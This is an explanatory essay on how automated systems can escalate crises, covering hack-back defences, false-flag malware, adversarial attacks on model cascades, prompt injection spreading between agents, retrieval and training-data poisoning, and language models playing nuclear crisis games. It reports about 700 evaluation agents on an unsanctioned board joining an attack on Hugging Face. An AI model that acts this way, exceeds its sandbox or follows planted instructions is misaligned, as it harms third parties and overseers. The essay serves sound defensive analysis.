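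Hackers routinely hide by relaying an attack through a series of computers in different countries, so that the victim sees only the last one. Snowden said that to trace the attack, an investigator must either break into each computer in turn or already be spying on every link between them. An automated system that tried to trace attacks properly might therefore have to break into computers in several neutral countries before it could select a target.

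The cryptographer Matt Blaze told Zetter that nobody would build such a system without taking relays into account, because nearly all attacks use them. That is a fair reply to the simplest version of the objection, but Blaze also thought that hacking back would remain a problem. Knowing that the visible source may be innocent does not identify the attacker. If the system judged a million connections a day and mistook only one in 100,000 for an attack, it would strike ten innocent computers daily.

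Even a counterattack that hits the correct computer can cause unexpected damage. Snowden claimed that in 2012 the NSA accidentally disabled a major Syrian router while trying to hack it, which temporarily crippled the country's internet access. If he is right, people misjudged the effects of an operation they had time to plan. A program that retaliated in seconds would have less information about its target.

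### The false clues in Olympic Destroyer

Relays disguise where an attack comes from. Attackers can also plant false evidence about who wrote the software, as they did at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. Just before the opening ceremony, a self-spreading program called Olympic Destroyer shut down display monitors, the wifi and the Olympic website, according to ITWeb's *Cybersecurity firm analyses Olympic Games malware* (2018). Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* reported that Russia, China and North Korea were each suspected.

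The security company Kaspersky found two similarities between Olympic Destroyer and earlier software from the Lazarus group, which has links to North Korea. Both programs erased files in much the same way, but Kaspersky considered this weak evidence. They also had identical "Rich headers", blocks of data that record which tools a programmer used to build a Windows program. SecurityWeek reported that the header matched no other files in Kaspersky's database.

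An automated system that attributed attacks by comparing such fingerprints would have identified North Korea as the source with high confidence. But Kaspersky's researchers had noticed inconsistencies while investigating at a site in South Korea. They found that the header did not match the program it belonged to, and concluded that somebody had deliberately copied it from Lazarus software.

Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky said that, as far as the company knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before. The attackers predicted that someone would examine it and counted on the forgery being very hard to prove. They were therefore trying to deceive careful investigators, who would trust a clue more if they had to work to find it.

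Kaspersky exposed the forgery within about a month, but its account, *The Olympic False Flag*, still called the attacker's identity an open question. Some of the attackers' methods resembled those of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but a forger could have imitated these too. In October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, a US grand jury charged six Russian military intelligence officers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the indictment accuses them of making the code look like the Lazarus group's work. An indictment is only an accusation, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also blamed Russian military intelligence "with high confidence", according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*.

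The case shows that attackers can fake a fingerprint well enough to fool a simple comparison. They may only have wanted to avoid blame, not to provoke an attack on North Korea, and Kaspersky said that nobody could fully understand their motives. If South Korea had had a system that retaliated against whoever the fingerprint identified, the result would have been much the same whatever the attackers intended.

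### Could two defences fight each other?

The worst outcome would be a loop in which each side's defences treat the other's retaliation as a new attack. Defense One's 2015 essay *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* illustrates the danger with two booksellers on Amazon. One seller's program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, while the other's program charged 0.9983 times the first's. Each rule makes some sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent every round. The price of a textbook on fly genetics eventually passed $23.6 million, which would take about 52 rounds from a starting price of $100.

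In the essay's military version, country A breaks into country B's network to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, A's defences respond in kind, and so on. As the attacks multiply, they cross thresholds that permit retaliation against more networks, and people cannot keep up.

Several of these steps are harder than repricing a book. B first has to detect the intrusion, which spies try to hide, sometimes for months. B's software then has to trace the attack. If it strikes a relay in a third country by mistake, the loop between A and B stops, although the third country may now have a grievance. The counterattack also has to work. Flooding a computer with traffic is fairly simple, but breaking into one requires a weakness that the attacker knows how to exploit. Snowden compared hacking an unfamiliar router from a distance to trying "to shoot the moon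 with a rifle". Finally, A's automated defences will respond only if the counterattack reaches a computer they protect.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these obstacles matter. Suppose a counterattack has a 90 per cent chance of setting off the other side's defences, which then have a 50 per cent chance of tracing it correctly and an 80 per cent chance of hitting back successfully. The gain is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.36, and the exchange soon dies out. But if every counterattack comes from five computers and the other side responds to each computer separately, the gain rises to 1.8 and the exchange can grow. Limiting the defences to one response per incident would bring the gain back to 0.36.

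A Defense One essay argues that people who noticed the exchange would find it hard to end, because whichever country stopped hacking back first would be very vulnerable. This seems overstated, because a country can stop retaliating and still block attacks and isolate its own machines. It would lose some protection, since Zetter points out that an attacker can alter malicious code to get past a block, while a counterattack might disable the source. But it would lose much less than if it gave up its defences.

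### What states are known to do

No state has publicly acknowledged a system that retaliates against cyberattacks without human approval, and the public record on MonsterMind does not establish that such a system existed. Defense One said in 2015 that hacking back was not US policy and was not expected to become so. Wilson and Donnelly (2026) describe fully autonomous cyber warfare between AI systems as "not a current capability". However, their paper relies heavily on material from technology companies and is not strong evidence about capabilities that governments keep secret.

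The technology for parts of such a system is public. In a DARPA contest in 2016, machines had to repair flaws in their own software within seconds while finding weaknesses in their opponents'. They competed on a closed network against programs built for the contest, so identifying an opponent was much easier than it would be on the internet.

Rules for conventional weapons may not cover automated cyber defences. The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons excluded cyber systems, Vignard notes in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN institute UNIDIR. People familiar with the directive said the exclusion was practical, because the special problems of cyber operations would have delayed an urgent policy. Vignard adds that automated responses to network threats already happen too fast for people to observe or control in real time, and asks at what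 point such a response becomes autonomous.

Cyberattacks between states have seldom escalated when people have decided how to respond. Stuxnet, the sabotage program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is probably the best-known example. Snowden called it a US-authorised campaign and said that Iran retaliated by erasing computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but the exchange did not lead to war. The Russian officers charged over the Olympics were also accused of causing blackouts in Ukraine and of releasing NotPetya, which cost just three of its victims nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The US responded with a criminal indictment. Ukraine is a less useful example of restraint, because it was already fighting Russian-backed forces when the blackouts happened.

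Larger studies have found similar results. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined more than 250 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that the operations rarely escalated. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019), Americans were less willing to respond with force to a cyberattack than to a physical attack that did the same damage.

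This record is reassuring about governments, but it is much weaker evidence about automated retaliation. In these cases, officials had weeks or months to find out who was responsible, and they could choose to do nothing. A system that retaliated within seconds would remove both reasons for restraint.

### Attacks on chains of language models

Companies increasingly use language models for quick judgements like those a security filter makes. To save money, some arrange the models in a cascade. A small, cheap model answers first, and a decision module, usually another small model, judges whether the answer is good enough. If not, the query goes to a larger, more expensive model. Engineers call this step "escalation", in a sense unrelated to conflict.

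In *When Efficiency Backfires*, published in May 2026, Sun, Chen and Li tested whether an attacker could manipulate these decisions. They added a string of text to the end of each query, chosen to mislead the small model, the decision module or both. The experiments covered nine datasets and 33 arrangements of two or three models. In the main tests, the attacker knew how the small model and the decision module worked.

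The attacker's two aims, causing wrong answers and raising the owner's costs, conflict. Stopping a query at the small model makes a wrong answer more likely, because the larger model can't correct it, but also saves the owner money. Sending the query on costs the owner more but gives the larger model a chance to get it right. In the most damaging cases, accuracy fell by 84.6 per cent under one setting, and cost rose by 148.9 per cent under the opposite one. Results for a news headline classification task show the trade-off.

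| Wrong answers that the attacker tries to send on to the larger model | Accuracy | Average cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78% | 13.4 |
| None | 23% | 7.3 |
| One in five | 41% | 14.6 |
| All | 63% | 22.5 |

With the one-in-five setting, the attack made the system less accurate and slightly more expensive, so an attacker can partly achieve both aims at once.

Sun and colleagues also reused their attack text on cascades it was not designed for. In four tests on cascades of models available only through an online interface, accuracy fell from 91–94 per cent to 74–76 per cent. The cost also fell, by 15 to 45 per cent, because more queries stopped at the cheap model, although Sun and colleagues write that the attack increased costs here too.

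Filters that look for strange text helped only partly. The strictest setting of one filter stopped about 80 per cent of attacks on the headline task, but also interfered with about 46 per cent of legitimate queries. A gentler filter stopped only about a quarter of attacks and interfered with fewer than 7 per cent of legitimate queries.

In these experiments, each query moves in one direction and stops at the last model. This limits the damage, so the experiments do not demonstrate runaway escalation. In one of the cascades, the small model used 0.5 units per query, the large model 25.2, and the average query 10.4. If an attacker forced every query through both models, the average would rise to about 25.7, or two and a half times the normal level. An attacker could still overload a shared service by sending many such queries, as Sun and colleagues point out, but would have to keep sending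 them.

The weakness of a quick first judgement does carry over to cyber defence. Suppose a security team uses a small model to decide which alerts need a full investigation. An adversary who can influence the text of an alert might get a real intrusion dismissed, or overwhelm the investigators with false alarms. Sun and colleagues expect similar weaknesses in systems of AI agents, but they did not test any.

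### When one agent misleads another

Agents can be more dangerous than a cascade because they act on one another's messages and can pass them on in any direction. An adversary might hide a prompt injection in a web page so that an agent reading the page gives the others harmful instructions.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov built teams of AI agents in which a coordinating agent assigned work to the others, and had one agent read a malicious web page. Teams based on GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 58 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the software that coordinated them. The attack could succeed even if each agent resisted prompt injection when tested alone.

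One reason may be that agents trust other agents too much. In the first version of *The Dark Side of LLMs* (July 2025), Lupinacci and colleagues tried to get 17 language models to install malicious software. Seven did so when the instruction came directly in a prompt, and 14 when it came from another agent. An agent that refuses malicious instructions from outsiders therefore offers limited protection if an adversary can first manipulate another agent it works with.

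Neither experiment measured how far an instruction spreads through a large population. An agent can run the attacker's code without persuading the next agent to repeat the instruction, in which case no chain forms. If each agent has an 80 per cent chance of passing an instruction to one other, the chance that it survives ten steps is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. But if 1,000 agents read the same message board, a single post could persuade about 800 of them at once, much as one false headline did with the simulated trading agents. The way agents communicate may therefore affect the spread more than how easily each one is persuaded.

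The AI evaluation organisation METR (August 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that one course of action can spread to more than half of a large group of agents. However, no outside adversary started it, so it is not evidence that a planted message could have the same effect.

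## The 2026 false report on a Chinese ship, and AI advice in crises

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN published the story on 18 September 2026, citing four people familiar with the episode. No published account mentions an adversary causing the error, but intelligence staff increasingly use language models to process documents and messages that other governments can tamper with, so an adversary might be able to cause a similar error on purpose.

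### From a chatbot's answer to a planned boarding

According to Ynetnews's detailed summary of CNN's story, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. The information about the manifest came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public material with signals intelligence from intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

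Commanders treated the report like any other. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, two of CNN's sources described armed troops preparing to board, and others confirmed that US aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials checked the original data, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

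The trigger was a chatbot's hallucination, a plausible but false answer. The second use of AI added no new facts but helped amplify the mistake. Anyone reading the chat would have known where the answer came from, but in the official format it looked like the work of an analyst who had checked the sources. Commanders who had never seen the chat had no reason to doubt it. Officials stopped the chain of events by comparing the finding with the evidence behind it, much as officers in 1979 checked their screens against satellites and radars.

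It is unclear from the published accounts why the officials looked again. If every boarding requires such a check, the safeguard worked, though very late, but the next false report may get through if officials caught this one only because one officer happened to be curious.

### How close it came to a conflict

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Nobody has published the ship's name or the date. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that there is no information about what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

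One of the sources told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Some coverage went further. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentioned World War III, and Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* described the planned boarding as an attack. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complained that the public was worrying about rogue AI while ignoring an episode that could have led to human extinction.

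A boarding would have been several steps away from any of this. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* predicted a significant diplomatic incident, which seems more likely. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck in the region for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. So intelligence services can make this kind of mistake without AI, and it need not lead to war. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because China agreed to the 1993 inspection, whereas the troops in 2026 were preparing to board by force during a war.

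### The official response

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately reply either, according to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*.

Within two days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for an investigation. In a letter quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the case. They also want standards strict enough that no intelligence report in circulation contains AI-generated errors. No standard can guarantee that, and reports by human analysts contain errors too.

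The letter also mentions a February US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 people. The senators cite public reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data. But according to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), CNN had earlier reported that commanders ignored a warning about the age of the intelligence. If so, better software alone would not have prevented the strike.

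On 23 September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI official, rejected calls to slow AI development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* quotes him as saying that up to 2 million people a week now use GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and that only about 80,000 people in the department had used AI before the platform existed. Oversight has grown much less. By February 2026, the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By early November, neither the Pentagon nor an inspector general appears to have publicly confirmed or denied CNN's account.

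With so many users, even a careful organisation will circulate some false findings. TechRadar reports that GenAI.mil received tens of millions of prompts in five months. If it received 30 million, and one in 10,000 produced an intelligence finding that somebody might act on, there would be 3,000 such findings. If 2 per cent were seriously wrong and analysts caught nine out of ten errors, six false findings would still circulate. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

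### Planting false material for a chatbot to find

An adversary who wanted the United States to board an innocent ship could falsify its manifest to make ordinary goods look like weapons, the reverse of what smugglers do. Anyone who knows that a channel is being monitored can also deceive signals intelligence by sending false messages over it. The Allies did this in 1944 with fake radio traffic that misled Germany about where they would land in France. These methods work without AI, but a language model gives the adversary more places to plant a falsehood and makes it less likely that a person will look at the raw material and notice something odd.

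Accounts of the ship episode differ on who combined the public and secret material. In most versions the chatbot did, while in the Indian Express version the analyst gave it both. The difference would matter to an attacker. If the chatbot searched public sources by itself, a false web page might have been enough to mislead it, but if the analyst selected everything, an attacker would have had to deceive the analyst first.

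Many chatbots answer questions by retrieval. The software searches a collection of documents for the passages that best match the question, and the model bases its answer on them. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou and colleagues planted false passages in collections containing millions of texts. Five passages per question were enough to produce the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. With PaLM 2, an older Google model, the rate on one standard set of questions was 97 per cent, even though the attacker had no access to the model or the search software. The attacker had to know the question in advance and be able to add documents to the collection. Adding documents is easy if the collection includes the public web, but to get one into a classified database, an attacker would have to create something that an intelligence agency would collect.

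There is also disputed evidence from outside the laboratory. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of the tests. Later that year, researchers writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* put different questions to four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5 per cent of the answers. They argued that chatbots mostly cite such sites when there is little reliable material on the subject, which they call a data void.

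Their result is reassuring about famous events, which thousands of reliable sources cover, but less so about the cargo of one merchant ship. There may be hardly any genuine public information about that cargo, so little would contradict a planted document.

Data poisoning can also target a model's training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mixed poisoned documents into the training data of language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. About 250 documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared, although the largest had trained on 20 times as much data as the smallest. The researchers could add the documents directly, whereas an outsider would have to publish them and hope that a developer collected them and did not filter them out. Teaching a model to produce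 gibberish is also easier than teaching it a convincing lie.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) did test lies, replacing 0.001 per cent of the training text with false claims about vaccines. Harmful answers increased by 4.8 per cent. The poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a buyer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning. But such a small increase is of little use to an attacker who needs one particular error on one particular day. Because training ends long before anyone asks about a particular ship, the attacker could only teach the model some general falsehood, such as that an ordinary machine part has no civilian use.

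If government tools are based on commercial models, an attack on a commercial model's training could also affect the government tools. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

### Hidden instructions and plain lies

Retrieved documents can also carry a prompt injection. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the assistant later retrieved the email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions and leak confidential data, even if the employee had never opened the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

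Most individual attempts at prompt injection fail. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. Over 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. At that rate, an attacker who made 30 independent attempts would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. But contestants could see what failed and try something else, whereas somebody planting documents for a foreign intelligence service would rarely find out what happened to the documents.

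A plain lie may work better than a hidden instruction, as it did against Wang and Saxena's trading agent. Like that agent, an intelligence chatbot is meant to take reports into account, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would not flag a false report.

These experiments measure only whether an attacker can mislead a model. None reproduces the process in an intelligence agency, where an analyst reviews the model's answer, commanders decide whether to act, and somebody may check the evidence again. But even without an attacker, the false report about the Chinese ship got past everyone except the last group of officials.

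An attacker might also deceive the last group of officials. They uncovered the accident because the original data did not support the chatbot's conclusion. If somebody had falsified the manifest or planted a matching message, the data would have supported the conclusion, and checking it would have made the officials more confident. They would have needed independent confirmation to expose the deception, such as a photograph of the cargo being loaded or an answer from the port.

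It is harder to say who would want this. China would gain little by framing its own ship, unless it wanted to embarrass the United States. A third party that wanted the two countries to clash would have a clearer motive, and its deception would be an attempt at catalytic escalation. More often, a state will want an analyst's chatbot to overlook a real weapons shipment. The same methods would serve that purpose, and a successful attack would leave nothing to investigate.

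### Three summaries of one false report

Officials who want confirmation often look for other reports, but several reports may all depend on one source. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military exercise in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. At some point the label "exercise" is dropped, and an officer receives three consistent documents about a strike that never happened.

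A calculation with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that the chance of a given ship carrying weapons components is 1 in 1,000, and that a report of them is ten times as likely if they are aboard as if they are not. The odds start at 1 to 999. Each independent report multiplies them by 10, so three reports bring them to 1,000 to 999, or about 50 per cent. If all three are summaries of the same report, they count only once, and the odds are 10 to 999, or about 1 per cent. An officer who mistakes the summaries for independent reports will think the cargo about 50 times as likely as it is.

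Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, and it is much older than AI. Language models make it harder to detect because they reword what they summarise. An alert reader may recognise a copied paragraph, but three AI summaries of the same report can use different words and emphasise different details without adding any information.

The coverage of the Chinese ship is itself an example. Newspapers in several countries carried the story, but they were all retelling CNN's report, so the number of newspapers is not evidence that the story is true. CNN's four sources are better evidence if they learned of the episode separately.

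Several agencies can also reach the same wrong conclusion without copying one another if they use the same model. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, which appears to be based on her essay, warns that the CIA, the State Department and the armed services could all rely on the same foundation models and overlapping data. A president could then receive many assessments that agree only because they come from the same models and data.

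The same summary describes how a single number can hide disagreement. In 2011 President Obama's advisers had much the same evidence but disagreed about how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. An AI system might have combined their views into one figure, such as 63.7 per cent. The figure would have looked more precise than the advisers' estimates, but Obama would no longer have known that they disagreed or which evidence each of them distrusted. Someone who had planted part of that evidence would also have benefited, because the average would have hidden an adviser's doubts about it.

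### Language models in simulated crises

A chatbot can also mislead a government by giving bad advice based on accurate information. Researchers have studied this by having language models play governments in fictional crises.

In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of simulated nations. All five tended to escalate, occasionally as far as using nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly made the same choices as the experts, but the models could be more aggressive and differed significantly on particular actions. Later, Jensen and colleagues compared seven models on 400 scenarios and found large differences between them. The models were most aggressive when playing the United States or the United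 Kingdom.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could reduce the escalation that Rivera and colleagues had found. They reused the earlier game, in which eight nations, all played by the same model, each choose from 27 actions a day for 14 days. After each day, a language model summarises the state of the world for the next. Every action has an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Elbaum and Panter started the game without a crisis and used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small, freely available model with little safety training.

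The researchers varied the prompt and the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and ran the game ten times for each version. One prompt added a 50-word summary, written with ChatGPT, of research on escalation. Another told the model to write out, before acting, how it would balance its objectives against the risk of provoking its opponents. A third told it to write about ways to de-escalate.

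| Version | Average escalation score per nation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of escalation research | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Writing about objectives and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Writing about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The lowest temperature and the de-escalation prompt each cut violent actions by more than 80 per cent. Escalation scores still rose over the 14 days, reaching about 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 in the original version.

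There were no nuclear actions with the de-escalation prompt, but this may have been chance. The original version averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per nation in each game, or about six across all ten games. If all of them happened in one game, the chance of a game with any nuclear action was about one in ten, and ten games in a row would have none about 35 per cent of the time even if the prompt had no effect.

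Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used much stronger models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Some games involved disputed territory or scarce resources, and others a government's survival. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne measured escalation on a ladder of actions from surrender to all-out nuclear war, based on the work of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn.

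In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities. All-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to concessions. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but far more aggressive under a deadline.

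### Do the simulations predict real advice?

A model playing a game may behave differently from one advising a government. The games give models a fixed list of actions, and nobody dies if they choose badly. Language models are also trained on a great deal of fiction and strategic theory in which crises get worse, so a model that escalates may be continuing a familiar kind of story. In some preliminary experiments from 2026, AI players sometimes avoided war until the researchers changed an objective. Eurasia Review notes that neither these experiments nor the 2024 study can be used to estimate how likely AI is to cause a real conflict.

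The researchers accept much of this. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game is artificial, that they tested only one model, and that they did not measure whether nations achieved anything besides avoiding escalation. They reply that they made the test hard by choosing a model with little safety training, which should be difficult to restrain. But a model that just does what the latest instruction suggests would also have produced their result. Payne does not expect governments to hand control of nuclear weapons to chatbots. He thinks the simulations are useful for studying how models reason under pressure, if researchers compare them with what is known about human decisions.

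Elbaum and Panter criticize the earlier studies for testing models without careful prompts or settings. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, especially since governments will use them anyway. Their results do show that a model's high escalation score is not fixed. But if fewer than 50 extra words can cut the score by more than half, other words could presumably raise it. The experiments with planted documents show that people other than the user can add words to what a model processes. Elbaum and Panter did not test whether a careful prompt would still lower the score despite such interference.

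None of these simulations tested how the models would respond to a forged intelligence report. Payne's came closest. Its models could mislead each other about their intentions, and the simulation imitated accidents by making some actions more severe than the model had chosen, which happened at least once in 86 per cent of the games. Such an action gave the opponent misleading evidence about the other side's plans, but not false evidence of an event that never took place, such as an invented missile launch or cargo of weapons parts.

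According to published accounts of the Chinese ship incident, the chatbot supplied a false fact but did not recommend boarding the ship. People decided how to respond. Even a model with a perfect record in Elbaum and Panter's game could supply a false fact in the same way, because the game scores a model's actions and does not test whether it can tell a true report from a false one.

An experiment could test both at once by giving models the same crisis with a genuine report, a forged report, or three differently worded summaries of the forgery. If models recommended stronger action after the three summaries than after the single forged report, they would be making the officer's mistake of counting copies as confirmation. Researchers could also give the summaries to experienced officers, with and without the original documents, to see whether they notice the common source more often than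 the models do.

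## Safeguards, and how an adversary can turn them against the system

Officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship only after aircraft were in the air. Other safeguards act earlier. Each has a drawback, usually a loss of speed, and an adversary who knows how a safeguard works may be able to avoid it or deliberately trigger it.

### What each safeguard costs

The fastest safeguards keep false inputs out. A computer can check the digital signature on a message in less than a thousandth of a second, and a good signature scheme stays secure even if the opponent knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. But a signature shows only who sent a message. The hackers who falsely reported explosions at the White House in 2013 controlled the Associated Press's account, so their tweet would have passed a check on the sender.

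Caps on what a system may do lower the gain. They cause no delay until the system reaches them, but they also limit its response to a real threat. Cutting the gain from 0.9 to 0.5 shortens the average chain from ten reactions to two, so even an adversary who knows about the cap needs five triggers to do the damage that one did before. This is one reason to prefer prevention to detection, as Nagaraj and Lee do. However, the cap has to cover the total number of responses across all incidents. If a cyber defence may respond once per incident, an adversary can trigger more responses by faking more incidents.

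Independent confirmation ended the US nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980. It can take seconds if the second source is a radar, or hours if it is a port official. An opponent who knows which sources a system consults also knows what to forge, so confirmation helps only if the second source is much harder to forge than the first.

A telephone line between two governments has no drawbacks before a mistake happens, and afterwards it can prevent the next reaction. It works best when a third party is trying to make them fight, and less well when they are enemies, because a government that fired deliberately can call and claim it was an accident.

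The remaining option is to add delay. Stock exchanges have done this for decades and kept detailed records, so trading halts are the best-measured of these safeguards.

### The price bands adopted after 2010

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges tried trading pauses for individual shares, then replaced them in April 2013 with a system called limit up-limit down. The SEC made it permanent in 2019.

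Under the LULD Plan, a computer averages each share's trade prices over the previous five minutes. For most of the trading day, shares in large companies can trade only within 5 per cent of that average, and most other shares only within 10 per cent. If the average is $100, a large company's shares can trade only between $95 and $105. When the lowest offer to sell falls to $95, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel every sell order at that price. If they don't, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and can extend the pause.

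The band blocks a single absurd trade without stopping the market, and the pause gives traders time to agree on a new price if the old one was wrong. But the average price around which the band is set also moves, as it did in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash. If trades are evenly spread, a share that falls steadily by 1.2 per cent a minute stays inside a 5 per cent band and loses about 11 per cent in ten minutes. An adversary who can control the speed of a fall could therefore avoid a pause.

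The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) cites evidence that the bands work. The SEC's economists found, using some methods, that the bands reduced brief, extreme price swings more than the earlier pauses had. Exchanges also cancelled fewer mistaken trades. The exchanges that run the system collected much of this evidence.

Independent researchers disagree about how trading pauses affect the market afterwards. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compared US pauses with similar price movements from before the pause rules existed. It found that pauses helped traders find a suitable price, but that afterwards prices were more volatile and it was harder to trade without moving them. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) found that pauses in Tokyo made later trading calmer and narrowed the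 gap between bids and asks. Kasahara and Yamada object that the US market may have changed in other ways between the two periods Hautsch and Horvath compared.

Kasahara and Yamada's method avoids this problem. Tokyo sets its limits in yen, so the percentage movement that triggers a pause depends on the share's price. Some shares are therefore more likely to pause than others for reasons unrelated to their condition. Kasahara and Yamada used this difference to estimate the effect of pauses on the shares of 500 large companies from 2014 to 2021. They found that traders placed orders during pauses that pushed the price back.

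The Tokyo result may not apply to pauses in New York. Most of the Tokyo pauses happened at the morning opening, half ended within three minutes, and a pause there can end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive. The benefit was also smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, particularly when the whole market was falling, and an adversary looking for a fragile market would choose such a day.

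The length of a pause may matter as well. Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002), in *Nasdaq trading halts*, studied halts for company news. When trading resumed after a five-minute period for posting prices, volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level. It rose much less when trading resumed the next day after a 90-minute period. But traders in the next-day cases also had a night to think about the news, so the longer period may not explain the whole difference.

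A pause can help the market even if it harms the paused share. Brugler and Linton found that in falling markets, longer pauses worsened trading in the paused share, but pauses limited the spread of disorder to other shares. In rising markets, pauses helped disorder spread. A pause during a fall may therefore reduce how strongly disorder in one share affects others, which a study of only the paused share would miss.

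### The halts of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after falls around the world. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), E-mini futures had reached their 5 per cent limit before the stock market opened. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35 and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

The price bands caused 1,278 trading pauses that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of these products are funds that trade like shares. Trading in one fund paused 11 times.

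By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns, but they could not do this reliably while some shares had not started trading and others kept pausing. A pause in one share or fund therefore made others harder to price, which could lead to more pauses.

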